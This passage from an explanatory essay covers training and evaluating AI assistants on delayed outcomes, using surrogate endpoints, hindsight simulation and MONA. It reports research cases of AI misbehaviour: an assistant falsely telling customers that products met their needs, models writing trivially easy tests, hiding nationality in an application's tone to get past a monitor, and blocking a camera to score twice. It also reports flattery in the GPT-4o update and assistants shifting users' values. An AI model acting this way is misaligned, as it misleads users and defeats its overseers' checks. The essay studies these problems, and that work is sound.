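In Ruth's case the job changed her values. An assistant could also change a person's values directly, by praising ambition over hundreds of conversations. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) extends the standard mathematics of decision-making to cover this. It replaces the usual single reward function, *R*, with a set of possible values, Θ, and a reward function *R*_θ for each θ in that set. The same person can therefore score the same event differently after their values change, and an AI system's actions can affect which values they have.

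A developer then has to decide whose scores to use. If the assistant scores Ruth's options by the values she will end up with, the well-paid job gets 20 and the quiet job 12, so it has an incentive to choose the well-paid job because that job will change her. Scoring by her original values removes that incentive, but would make an assistant keep pursuing promotions for Maya after she had stopped caring about them. The assistant could recommend only options that the person would approve of both before and after the change, but any demanding job changes people somewhat, so it might recommend very little.

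Carroll and colleagues compared eight natural definitions of alignment and found that each could either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to use. They also showed that existing training methods may systematically reward questionable influence. Their work doesn't establish how often deployed assistants change people's values. But Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or values, which suggests that immediate ratings could reward such influence. Collecting ratings five years later instead wouldn't remove the incentive, because an assistant that gives career advice could earn a good rating by changing the person's values to suit a job as well as by finding them a suitable one.

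Making an assistant accept correction doesn't solve this either. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to stop an AI agent from resisting changes to its goal. The agent scores each action by the results it would expect if it could refuse updates for free, and receives a small bonus for accepting them:

reward = predicted value if it refuses updates + δ (only if it accepts them)

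The agent therefore gains nothing by avoiding an update. Hudson proved that the method doesn't make the agent worse at its original goal, and tested it in two small grid worlds. But if the goal is a satisfied customer in five years, the agent will accept every correction and still prefer to turn Ruth into someone who is easy to satisfy. Hudson lists a change in the developer's preferences among the reasons for updating a goal, but leaves open which moment's preferences an AI should follow.

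### A record from the time of the choice

An operator can use both standards if it records what the principal wanted at the time of the choice. It can compare that record with what the assistant inferred to see whether the assistant misread the person, and with what the person wants now to see whether they have changed. The operator would then not change how the assistant reads people like Maya, but would update its notes about her before she delegates anything else. It would correct the misreading that harmed Tom, and the same misreading in Ruth's case, because the next person like her may not grow to like the job. But it would have no reason to urge Ruth to leave.

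The record has to date from before the outcome, so that knowing the result can't influence it. It also has to come from the principal, because the assistant's record of its own inference would always agree with that inference. Even a good record doesn't settle how much weight Ruth's later self deserves, and for some of the choices Paul describes, it may show only that the person didn't know what they wanted. A record can also be made too late. If the assistant had spent two years praising ambition before the job offers came, Ruth might have asked for the well-paid job herself, and a record made that day would show no error.

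## Early signs that stand in for late outcomes

A record of what someone wanted shows whether the assistant understood them, but not how the choice will turn out. To learn that, an operator can either wait years or find something it can measure within weeks that predicts the result. Medical researchers call this a surrogate endpoint. Doctors use blood pressure this way because measuring it takes a minute, while counting heart attacks takes years. A reliable early sign would let the mortgage operator notice a misreading in the first month instead of the thirty-seventh.

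### Prentice's condition

Researchers often chose early signs because they were correlated with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that this was not enough. A trial that finds no effect on the sign should be good evidence of no effect on the outcome, and a trial that finds an effect on one should be good evidence of an effect on the other. His main condition is that once you know the sign, the treatment tells you nothing more about the outcome:

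P(outcome | sign, treatment) = P(outcome | sign)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure. If the condition holds, a treated patient with a reading of 130 has the same chance of a heart attack as an untreated patient with the same reading. Prentice stated the condition in terms of the rate at which patients fall ill or die at each moment, given the history of the sign up to then. He also required the sign to carry some information about the outcome.

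The condition fails if the treatment affects the outcome in a way that doesn't involve the sign. Prentice discussed a plan to judge breast cancer screening by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis had almost no risk of dying of the disease, but strict enough that screened and unscreened women with the diagnosis died at the same rate.

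An early sign is therefore valid only for particular treatments. Prentice wrote that blood pressure may predict heart disease well enough to compare two blood pressure drugs, but is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Blood lead was likewise a poor early sign for the drug that lowered it in children without improving their test scores.

Molenberghs (2002) points out that the condition is also hard to verify. To show that the treatment makes no further difference among people with the same sign, researchers need the late outcomes that the sign was meant to replace.

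### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some patients have extra, irregular heartbeats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) describes these beats as a risk factor for death from heart disease. Doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress them, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this reduced sudden deaths.

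The researchers first tested whether a drug suppressed each patient's irregular beats. Only patients who responded entered the main comparison, in which 755 received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. So the drugs had already improved the early sign in everyone who took them. After an average of 10 months, 63 patients on the drugs and 26 on placebo had died (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

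| Cause of death | Drugs (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), 95% of patients on placebo were alive after a year, compared with 90% of those on the arrhythmia drugs. Most of the extra deaths were of the kind the drugs were supposed to prevent.

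If Prentice's condition had held, fewer irregular beats would have meant fewer deaths. The drugs must have harmed patients in some other way, and the researchers couldn't say how. Watching more signs might not have helped, because fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about as common in both groups, and only the count of deaths revealed the harm.

### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves an early sign that is positively correlated with the outcome, yet makes the outcome worse. For example, suppose the mortgage operator's early sign is whether a borrower accepts the recommended loan without asking for a change. The operator compares its old assistant with a new version that explains its recommendations more persuasively. Each serves 1,000 borrowers, and three years later the operator counts how many regret their loan.

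| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the first recommendation | 500 | 800 |
| Regret among those who accepted | 25 (5%) | 120 (15%) |
| Asked for a change | 500 | 200 |
| Regret among those who asked | 125 (25%) | 70 (35%) |
| Regret among all 1,000 | 150 (15%) | 190 (19%) |

The new version raises acceptance from 50% to 80%. With both versions, people who accept are much less likely to regret the loan than people who ask for a change. Yet the overall share of people who regret the loan rises from 15% to 19%.

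The difference comes from 300 borrowers who would have asked the old version for a change but whom the new version persuades to accept its first recommendation. As a result, 95 of them regret their loan instead of 55.

Checking the correlation would not have warned the operator, because the gap in regret is 20 percentage points with both versions. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) shows that the paradox can occur even when improving the sign causes better outcomes on average. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out: a better sign goes with a better outcome, the treatment doesn't worsen the sign, and people with the same sign do no worse with the treatment than without it. The new assistant fails the third condition, since 15% of those who accept its recommendation regret it,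 compared with 5% for the old one. The operator can't discover this until the data on regret comes in.

An early sign can also be right on average but wrong for some people. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work by Ma and colleagues that puts bounds on how many individuals a treatment could harm even though their early sign looks favourable. This distinction matters for an assistant that misreads only a few of its users.

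### Combining many early signs

A single measurement rarely captures every way in which a treatment affects people. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining many of them into a surrogate index. Researchers start with past records that contain both the early measurements *S* and the late outcome *Y*, along with facts about each person *X*, such as age. They use these to predict the outcome:

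index(*S*, *X*) = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*]

They then run a short experiment, calculate each participant's index, and estimate the long-term effect by subtracting the control group's average index from the treated group's. The economists' example is a job-training programme in California, where employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's assumptions. The groups in the experiment have to be comparable, which random assignment achieves. Prentice's condition has to hold for the combined measurements. The relationship between early measurements and late outcomes has to be the same in the new experiment as in the past records.

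More measurements make Prentice's condition more plausible because they cover more of the routes to the outcome. But *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that something unmeasured may affect both the early measurements and the outcome. For instance, people with more free time may use a service more this week and keep their subscription longer. An index built from their records would overestimate how much a change that increases use this week will help keep subscribers.

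In the mortgage example, an index would predict a change in the wrong direction. The operator would use the old version's records to predict regret of 5% among people who accept and 25% among people who ask for a change. Applying those rates to the new version gives (800 × 5% + 200 × 25%) / 1,000, or 9%. The operator would therefore expect regret to fall from 15% to 9%, but it would rise to 19%.

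### Tests of the surrogate index

In practice the method has done much better than that. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) checked it against 200 past experiments at Netflix, which tested 1,098 variants of the algorithms that personalise what members see. For each variant, the researchers used the first 14 days of data to predict the average result over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the actual result.

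The two methods led to the same statistical conclusion for about 95% of variants. About 79% of variants had no detectable effect after 63 days, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right that often, which makes the 95% less impressive than it sounds. The 95% may also be slightly too high. The index found no effect for about 86.5% of variants, and if that figure and the 79% are both right, the two methods must have disagreed on at least 7.5%.

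Launch decisions are a harder test of the index. Of the variants that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a clearly positive result after 63 days. These launches would have included only 65% of the variants that deserved one, but none that proved clearly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a good tradeoff for Netflix, which could make up for the missed variants by running about 53% more of the shorter experiments.

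*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes a new combination of early measurements that Netflix researchers checked against 123 past tests chosen for their similarity to the tests it would be used on. Netflix adopted it and had calculated it for 257 tests by the time of the paper. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with 18 months of actual revenue. From the second month on, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from the real effect. Choosing whom to target by early revenue alone did no better than the existing practice of the company in that study.

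*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. The experts broadly agreed that early and late effects seldom point in opposite directions. Microsoft, for example, had failed to find any experiment in which a clear early result later became a clear result in the opposite direction.

Early results can point in the opposite direction from later ones. Facebook switched off some of its filters against low-quality posts for a random group of users. The biggest effect came from the filters against clickbait, which is content with misleading headlines, and against pages crammed with advertising. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time fell by 0.5% after three weeks but rose after three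 months. In both cases people at first liked something that served them badly later, as can happen with a loan that has low payments and a large exit charge.

Reversals may be more common elsewhere. Companies usually stop experiments whose early results look bad, so they have few long records of changes that started badly. Their late outcomes are also mostly months away and mostly about continued use, and people can keep using a service that harms them. Sigerson and colleagues add that an early reading of the outcome itself, the kind of index Zhang and colleagues used, works poorly when the outcome is a rare, one-off event. A charge for leaving a mortgage is one such event, and almost nobody has paid it after 14 days.

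### The cost of false alarms

An early sign can also suggest harm from a choice that would have turned out well. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk didn't exist.

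| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Two of the 28 real risks were the destruction of the ozone layer and the use of DES in beef cattle. The four false alarms were about swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease.

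In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died. Every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic, so the appearance of another seemed a reliable early sign. President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the United States. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the minutes record no real discussion of this. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because a rare nerve disease was several times more common among vaccinated people.

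This doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, and judging it by how things turned out may be outcome bias. According to a volume from the US National Academies, the economist Talbot Page argued in 1978 that regulators should balance the expected cost of missed dangers against that of false alarms. The 1968 flu epidemic had cost the country 3.9 billion dollars. If the vaccine would have prevented a similar loss, spending 135 million dollars was worthwhile in purely financial terms if the chance of an epidemic was above about 3.5%. Storing the vaccine might have been better, because it would have allowed a later decision on whether to use it.

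Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, had criticised an earlier version of the analysis for calling risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements. If all 32 uncertain cases proved harmless, there could be as many as 36 false alarms. A commentary on the Cambridge Network website objects instead that governments can overreact to a real danger. Its example is a total ban on asbestos, which forces householders to treat old ceilings containing tiny amounts as hazardous waste. Hansen and Tickner's definition doesn't count such overreactions as false alarms.

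The definition also leaves out harmful alarms that didn't lead to regulation. The unfounded claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism led some parents to refuse the vaccine, but it is among the 11 unregulated cases. The 88 cases came from people looking for false alarms, so they don't show what share of all warnings prove false. The review is good evidence that critics exaggerated particular cases, but an operator can't use it to decide how many of its own warnings to believe.

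### Early signs for AI assistants

Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbots may present a similar problem to other online services, with changes to the model or its instructions taking the place of changes to a ranking algorithm. For a delegated choice, an operator could watch for several signs in the first few weeks:

| Early sign | Other reasons for it | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The person reverses the choice | Their circumstances changed, or a better offer appeared | People who can't afford to reverse it |
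| The person restates their goal, for example "I meant a loan I can leave" | They have just changed their mind | People who never learn what the assistant assumed |
| The person complains | The service was slow, or they disliked its tone | People who don't know that anything is wrong |

Thumbs-up ratings would be a poor addition, given what Sharma and colleagues found about them.

A mortgage usually takes weeks to complete, and until then the borrower can normally switch to another loan without paying the exit charge. A sign that appears in those weeks is therefore far more useful than one that appears a month later. Suppose the assistant misreads 200 borrowers in a month with 10,000 loans, and 60% of them restate their goal before completion, as do 10% of the other borrowers. If the operator flagged everyone who restated a goal, it would catch 120 of the misread borrowers and miss 80. It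 would also flag 980 borrowers whom the assistant had understood.

About 89% of the flags would be false alarms, and their cost would depend on the response. Phoning all 1,100 borrowers at 20 pounds each would cost 22,000 pounds and could prevent up to 504,000 pounds of losses, or 4,200 pounds for each misread borrower. Moving them all to a flexible loan without asking would prevent the same losses, but could cost the other 980 up to 3,000 pounds each in lost savings, or 2.94 million pounds in total. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, looked at 15 European Union laws and rulings and found no clear rule for how much evidence justifies precaution. An operator could set a clear rule in advance for which signs lead to a phone call and which are strong enough to withdraw a recommendation.

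### When a sign stops working

These figures assume that the operator knows how often misread borrowers restate their goal. The operator can learn that rate only by comparing early signs with later regret, which takes three years in the mortgage example. By then it will probably have replaced the model more than once. A new model amounts to a new treatment, and according to Prentice, a sign validated on one treatment doesn't automatically carry over to another. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that early measures work well only across experiments of the same kind and can go out of date.

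A better assistant might even make the early sign look worse. Suppose the new model tells every borrower what it has assumed about their plans to move. More of them will correct it, so the number of restated goals will rise while the number of unsuitable loans falls. An operator that still took more restated goals to mean more unsuitable loans would conclude that the new model understood people less well, and might go back to the previous model.

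Training the assistant to improve the sign is riskier still. One expert at the workshop described a company that finds a link between using a service after 7 days and using it after 60, then sends everyone a notification on day 7. Use on day 7 goes up, but users have no new reason to stay. Similarly, an assistant rewarded when fewer people reverse their choices could earn the reward by understanding people better, but also by explaining its choices more persuasively, like the new version in the invented example, or by recommending loans that are expensive to leave. Borrowers rarely reverse those loans, so training could favour the same mortgage that caused the trouble.

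All of this can happen without the assistant intending to deceive anyone. A milder form of the problem happens even without training on the early sign, if an operator tests many versions of its assistant and releases the one that draws the fewest complaints. Some versions will draw fewer complaints because they understand people better, and others because they are better at reassuring them.

An operator can reduce the danger by treating the early sign only as a reason to investigate, and by following a random sample of borrowers until the outcome is known. Sigerson and colleagues' experts thought even a few long experiments were very valuable for checking an early measure. A developer could also train on simulated outcomes instead of early reactions, though a simulation can be wrong too.

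The choice of sign also matters. A complaint is an indirect sign of an error, since the borrower has to notice a problem, care about it and find someone to tell. Asking the borrower to confirm or correct the assistant's assumption tests for the misreading directly, so a new model has fewer ways to break the link between the sign and the error. But training could make this sign unreliable too. An assistant rewarded when borrowers agree with its assumptions could learn to state them so vaguely that nobody would object. Almost everyone will confirm that they want "a loan that suits your plans", including the borrower who will have to move in three years.

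## Training assistants on predicted outcomes

Even a good early sign of a misreading appears only after the assistant has made its recommendation. Developers can also try to train assistants to make fewer choices that people later regret. This requires a training signal that reflects late results, but most assistants learn largely from signals that arrive within seconds.

### Learning from human ratings

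Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train assistants. Developers start with a model that can already produce reasonable answers. People, or another model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that reproduces these choices:

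P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. The developers then adjust the assistant to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

People usually rate an answer before acting on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that the rating therefore measures what people expect to happen, and that an assistant can raise expectations without improving the result. They tested this in a simulated shop. The assistant, a small model (Llama-2-7B), had access to the features of three products. A larger model played a customer who had to ask about them and might need, for example, a television with 8K resolution.

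The researchers gave each conversation a true value. It was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. After the assistant was trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation, its average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average true value was −0.71. The assistant had learned to claim that products met the requirement when they didn't.

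In the mortgage example, a rating given on the day of signing would favour an assistant that calls the loan a safe choice over one that mentions the 6,000-pound charge. This illustrates Wentworth's complaint that rewards can go to whoever makes problems less visible. *Position* (2026), which argues for assistants that serve people's well-being, adds that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and find it hard to turn them into frequent training signals.

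### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. This early assessment covers several changes made together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

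The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of them measured flattery. A small group of users seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The user trials relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to training, so they were unlikely to show that the signal was misleading.

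OpenAI began releasing the flattering update on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI could respond this quickly because the flattery was visible in the replies. A tendency to recommend the wrong mortgage would not have been apparent by Sunday. Restoring the earlier version also did nothing for anyone who had already acted on an impulse the update encouraged.

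In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. But for a choice like the mortgage, measuring long-term satisfaction takes years.

### Hindsight simulation

Liang and colleagues propose to simulate the outcome instead of waiting for it. Their method, hindsight simulation, works as follows:

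1. The assistant advises a person, or a model playing one.
2. The person acts on the advice, for example by buying a television.
3. A model simulates the result, for example that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
4. The person, or a model standing in for them, learns the result and then judges the advice.
5. The developer trains the assistant on these judgments, as in ordinary RLHF.

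The difference from ordinary RLHF lies in whose beliefs determine the rating. Let *U* be the total value to the person of everything that follows the conversation, with later events counting slightly less. Then

foresight value = E[*U*], using the person's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[*U*], using the simulator's beliefs about the world

In the earlier example, the borrower gains 3,000 pounds from the fixed-rate loan if they stay and loses 4,200 pounds if they move. The true chance of a move is 40%. Suppose a reassuring assistant leads the borrower to estimate it at 10%, and an imperfect simulator estimates it at 30%.

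| Assistant | Borrower's estimate of a move | Foresight value of the loan | Hindsight value of the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 40% | 120 pounds | 840 pounds |
| Reassuring | 10% | 2,280 pounds | 840 pounds |

Reassurance adds 2,160 pounds to the foresight value and nothing to the hindsight value. The simulator overrates the loan by 720 pounds whatever the assistant tells the borrower. This is why Liang and colleagues say that an imperfect simulator gives the assistant no incentive to mislead. Their claim holds only if the simulator's beliefs don't depend on the conversation, which a developer can arrange by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's instructions.

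The argument holds for a given choice, but the assistant can still earn reward by misleading people if that changes what they choose. The flexible loan is worth nothing extra, so a simulator that values the fixed loan at 840 pounds rewards the assistant whenever the borrower takes it. If the true chance of a move were 50%, the fixed loan would lose 600 pounds on average, and the simulator would still reward the assistant for talking the borrower into it.

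In the simulated shop, a rough simulator was nearly as useful as a good one. Simulating results with the large model raised the average true value from −0.71 to 0.18, and simulating them with the assistant's own, much weaker model raised it to 0.12.

The simulator also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues show that if it stops after *N* steps, its estimate of the difference between two assistants is off by at most

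γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*_max − *r*_min) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, and *r*_max and *r*_min are the best and worst possible values of a single step. With monthly steps and a γ of 0.99, a simulator that stops after 12 months could be wrong by up to 88% of the largest possible difference. One that stops after 60 months could still be wrong by up to 54%. A simulator that stopped after a year would never show the charge in month 36.

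### What 200 shoppers thought afterwards

Liang and colleagues also tested their method on 200 people recruited online, using 10 shopping scenarios. Each person was given a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight simulation. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

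| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have thought the two assistants equally good. This is strong evidence that ratings given at the end of a conversation can miss a large difference in how well the advice serves people.

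The study provides less evidence about slow harms. The exercise was short, with half the participants finishing in under five minutes, so nobody had time to forget the advice, change their mind or face consequences of their own. The assistants were small models based on versions of Llama from 2023 and 2024. A model also replaced the human judges during training. Its preferences matched the majority view of 30 people in each of the 10 scenarios the researchers checked, but with so few scenarios the true disagreement rate could still be about a quarter.

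The assistants also never had to work out what customers wanted, because each customer had a stated requirement. The harm came from false claims about products, so the experiment shows that hindsight can discourage lying. Whether it can prevent mistakes about what people want depends on what the simulator assumes about them. If the assistant's own model simulates the mortgage, it may repeat the assistant's wrong guess, so that the simulated borrower stays put for five years, pays no charge and rates the advice highly. Keeping the conversation out of the simulator's instructions doesn't correct a mistake that the assistant and the simulator share.

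A developer could reduce this problem by simulating several borrowers for each request, with the share who move taken from real records. Liang and colleagues list personalised simulation as future work, because people value the same outcome differently. Such refinements would not reveal a harm that nobody knows about. A simulator built on what doctors knew in 1950 would have predicted that the daughters of women who took DES would grow up healthy.

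Hindsight can also fail to reveal a better option. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, one for 950 dollars and one for 770. The assistant trained with hindsight simulation mentioned only the more expensive one, and the customer bought it. The simulated result covers only the product the customer buys, so it would show a dishwasher with the right racks, and the customer would never learn that the other model was 180 dollars cheaper. A simulation would miss the job left off a shortlist in the same way.

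### Later work on simulated and replayed outcomes

Several researchers have since trained assistants to look beyond the next reply. *MICA* (2026) trains an emotional-support assistant with a simulated user whose emotional needs change during the conversation. It combines a longer-term reward with a reward for each reply that brings the user closer to having those needs met.

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) used data from users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot that most of the researchers help to develop. They trained a model to predict 39 things a user might do after a reply, such as agreeing with it, reporting an insight or coming back within a given number of days. They then used combinations of these predictions to choose between possible replies in simulated conversations.

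Choosing replies by the predicted chance that the user would return had little effect, because a single reply barely changes that prediction. It raised the predicted share of returning users by 0.78 percentage points, while choosing replies by a mix of 26 signals raised it by 1.54. Rewarding agreement alone raised it by 1.47, but users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. Rewarding long messages encouraged people to dwell on their distress.

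The researchers trained a new version of Ash on the mix and compared it with the existing one for three weeks, with about 6,700 users on each. The share of users who returned after a week was 2.6 points higher with the new version, and its users expressed more positive feelings. But Zhu and colleagues couldn't measure changes in symptoms at this scale, so these results are only indirect evidence that users got better. Real users also agreed with the new version more often, whereas in the simulation every trained version that changed the rate of agreement lowered it. The live version started from a different model, which may explain the discrepancy.

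Replaying the past avoids some of the simulator's mistakes. *ReLiveGym* (2026) takes AI agents through weeks of real past events. After each simulated day, the agent receives a record of what it committed to and how things turned out. A mortgage operator could do something similar with requests from three years ago, since it could find out which borrowers moved. But a replay can't show how a borrower would have reacted to advice they never received.

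*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) uses outcomes to train an agent to judge its own chances of success. The agent predicts that its action will succeed, that it will fail, or that the result is too uncertain to call. Training then gives a different weight to cases where the prediction and the result disagree. This addresses a weakness of the mortgage assistant, which didn't ask about moving because it was too confident that it had understood the borrower. The method was designed for agents that quickly learn whether they succeeded, so using it for mortgages would require either a simulator or a three-year wait to see the outcomes.

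### MONA and the case against outcomes

Some researchers think that training on outcomes is dangerous even when the outcomes are accurate. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) is about reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Over several steps, a system can use an early action to make a later reward easier to get, and people may not notice because each action looks harmless by itself.

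Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of its future value:

ordinary training: *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

MONA: *r*₁ + *a*₁

Here *r*₁ is the immediate reward, the later *r* terms are future rewards, and *a*₁ is the overseer's approval. The overseer thinks about the future but doesn't see what happens. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later events or rewards. It still has an incentive to win the overseer's approval for its current action.

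Researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning rewards for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, so it scored well during training but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, its training score was lower but its programs were better.

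In the second setting, a model rewrote invented loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only its rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more warmly for some nationalities than others and used the tone to decide. With MONA, nationality had no effect on its decisions.

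In the third experiment, a simple program earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected this. Programs trained to plan further ahead learned to block the camera with one box so they could score twice, but the program trained with MONA didn't.

These are small, artificial tests designed to make reward hacking possible, and the two with language models had only two steps each. In one variation, Farquhar and colleagues had an unchanging copy of the model decide the loan, and used its decision as the approval in place of an overseer's judgment of the rewritten application. The hacking returned because the assistant learned to sway the copy with the tone of the application. An assistant trained with hindsight simulation could sway borrowers in the same way, since its reward depends on the choice they make.

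Farquhar and colleagues cite Liang and colleagues' work and argue that for future systems much more capable than people, it will be safer to rely on an overseer's foresight and deal with flattery by other means. They acknowledge that MONA doesn't stop flattery, since a reply can mislead without any planning over several steps. They also think today's systems probably don't need it. So the two methods address different problems. The mortgage assistant's misreading is a third problem, because it involves neither flattery nor a plan to exploit a reward.

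### Waiting for results or trusting a judge

A developer could also train on what happened to people, but by the time the results arrive, the model that gave the advice will probably be out of use. Training on real outcomes also gives a system an incentive to tamper with the measure. Suppose a developer rewards the assistant for each borrower who goes five years without paying the charge. The assistant can earn that reward by recommending flexible loans to people who may move, but also by persuading borrowers with fixed loans to turn down jobs in other cities. Persuading them would improve the measure by causing the worst harm in the example, the loss of a job the borrower wanted.

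An overseer can judge advice quickly, and the judgment doesn't depend on future events that the assistant could tamper with, but the assistant learns the overseer's blind spots. For example, an experienced adviser who believes that most people want the lowest monthly payment would approve the fixed loan every time.

| Training signal | Time until it is available | How an assistant could exploit it | What it misses |
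|---|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of a conversation | Seconds | Raise expectations | Anything that happens later |
| Rating after a simulated outcome | Minutes | Steer people towards choices the simulator overrates | Harms and wishes the simulator doesn't include |
| Overseer's judgment | Minutes to weeks | Make an action look better than it is | Whatever the overseer doesn't think of |
| Real outcome | Years | Influence the later measurement | Harms that nobody records |

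Farquhar and colleagues argue that the more an overseer's approval depends on actual outcomes, the higher the reward a system can reach and the weaker the protection against strategies nobody understands. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, where people bet on results, or commission a research team. But traders might notice the hidden hints in a loan application and correctly bet that the model will score well, which would lead the overseer to approve the cheating.

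In an earlier interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Christiano illustrated the underlying choice with an imagined AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse designs they don't understand, they permanently give up many of the things the AI could do for them.

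MONA in effect trains a system to propose only actions its overseer can see the point of. Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a system will miss some good actions, and give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would have given it no credit, but the players later recognised it as brilliant.

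That drawback is small for mortgages, since a good adviser can understand any sensible reason for choosing a loan, while waiting for the consequences is expensive for the borrower. This favours training on an overseer's judgment rather than on outcomes. But an overseer can understand every term of a loan without knowing whether this borrower minds being tied to it. Christiano's proposal for strengthening overseers, in which a person uses several copies of the current AI to help judge the next one, wouldn't supply that knowledge either, because the copies would probably misread the borrower in the same way.

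An overseer can still judge whether the assistant asked about the exit charge before the borrower signed, and can easily see that the question is worth asking whatever the answer turns out to be. A developer could reward that question without running a simulator or waiting three years.

But the overseer has to know which questions are worth asking, and the best way to learn this is from experience of late outcomes. A developer could show overseers what happened to earlier borrowers without crediting the assistant for any particular result. This would weaken the incentive to tamper but wouldn't make the records reliable. If an assistant has been talking borrowers out of moving, the records will show few charges, and the overseers may conclude that asking about moves wastes the borrower's time.

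## Setting up lagging indicators for delegated choices

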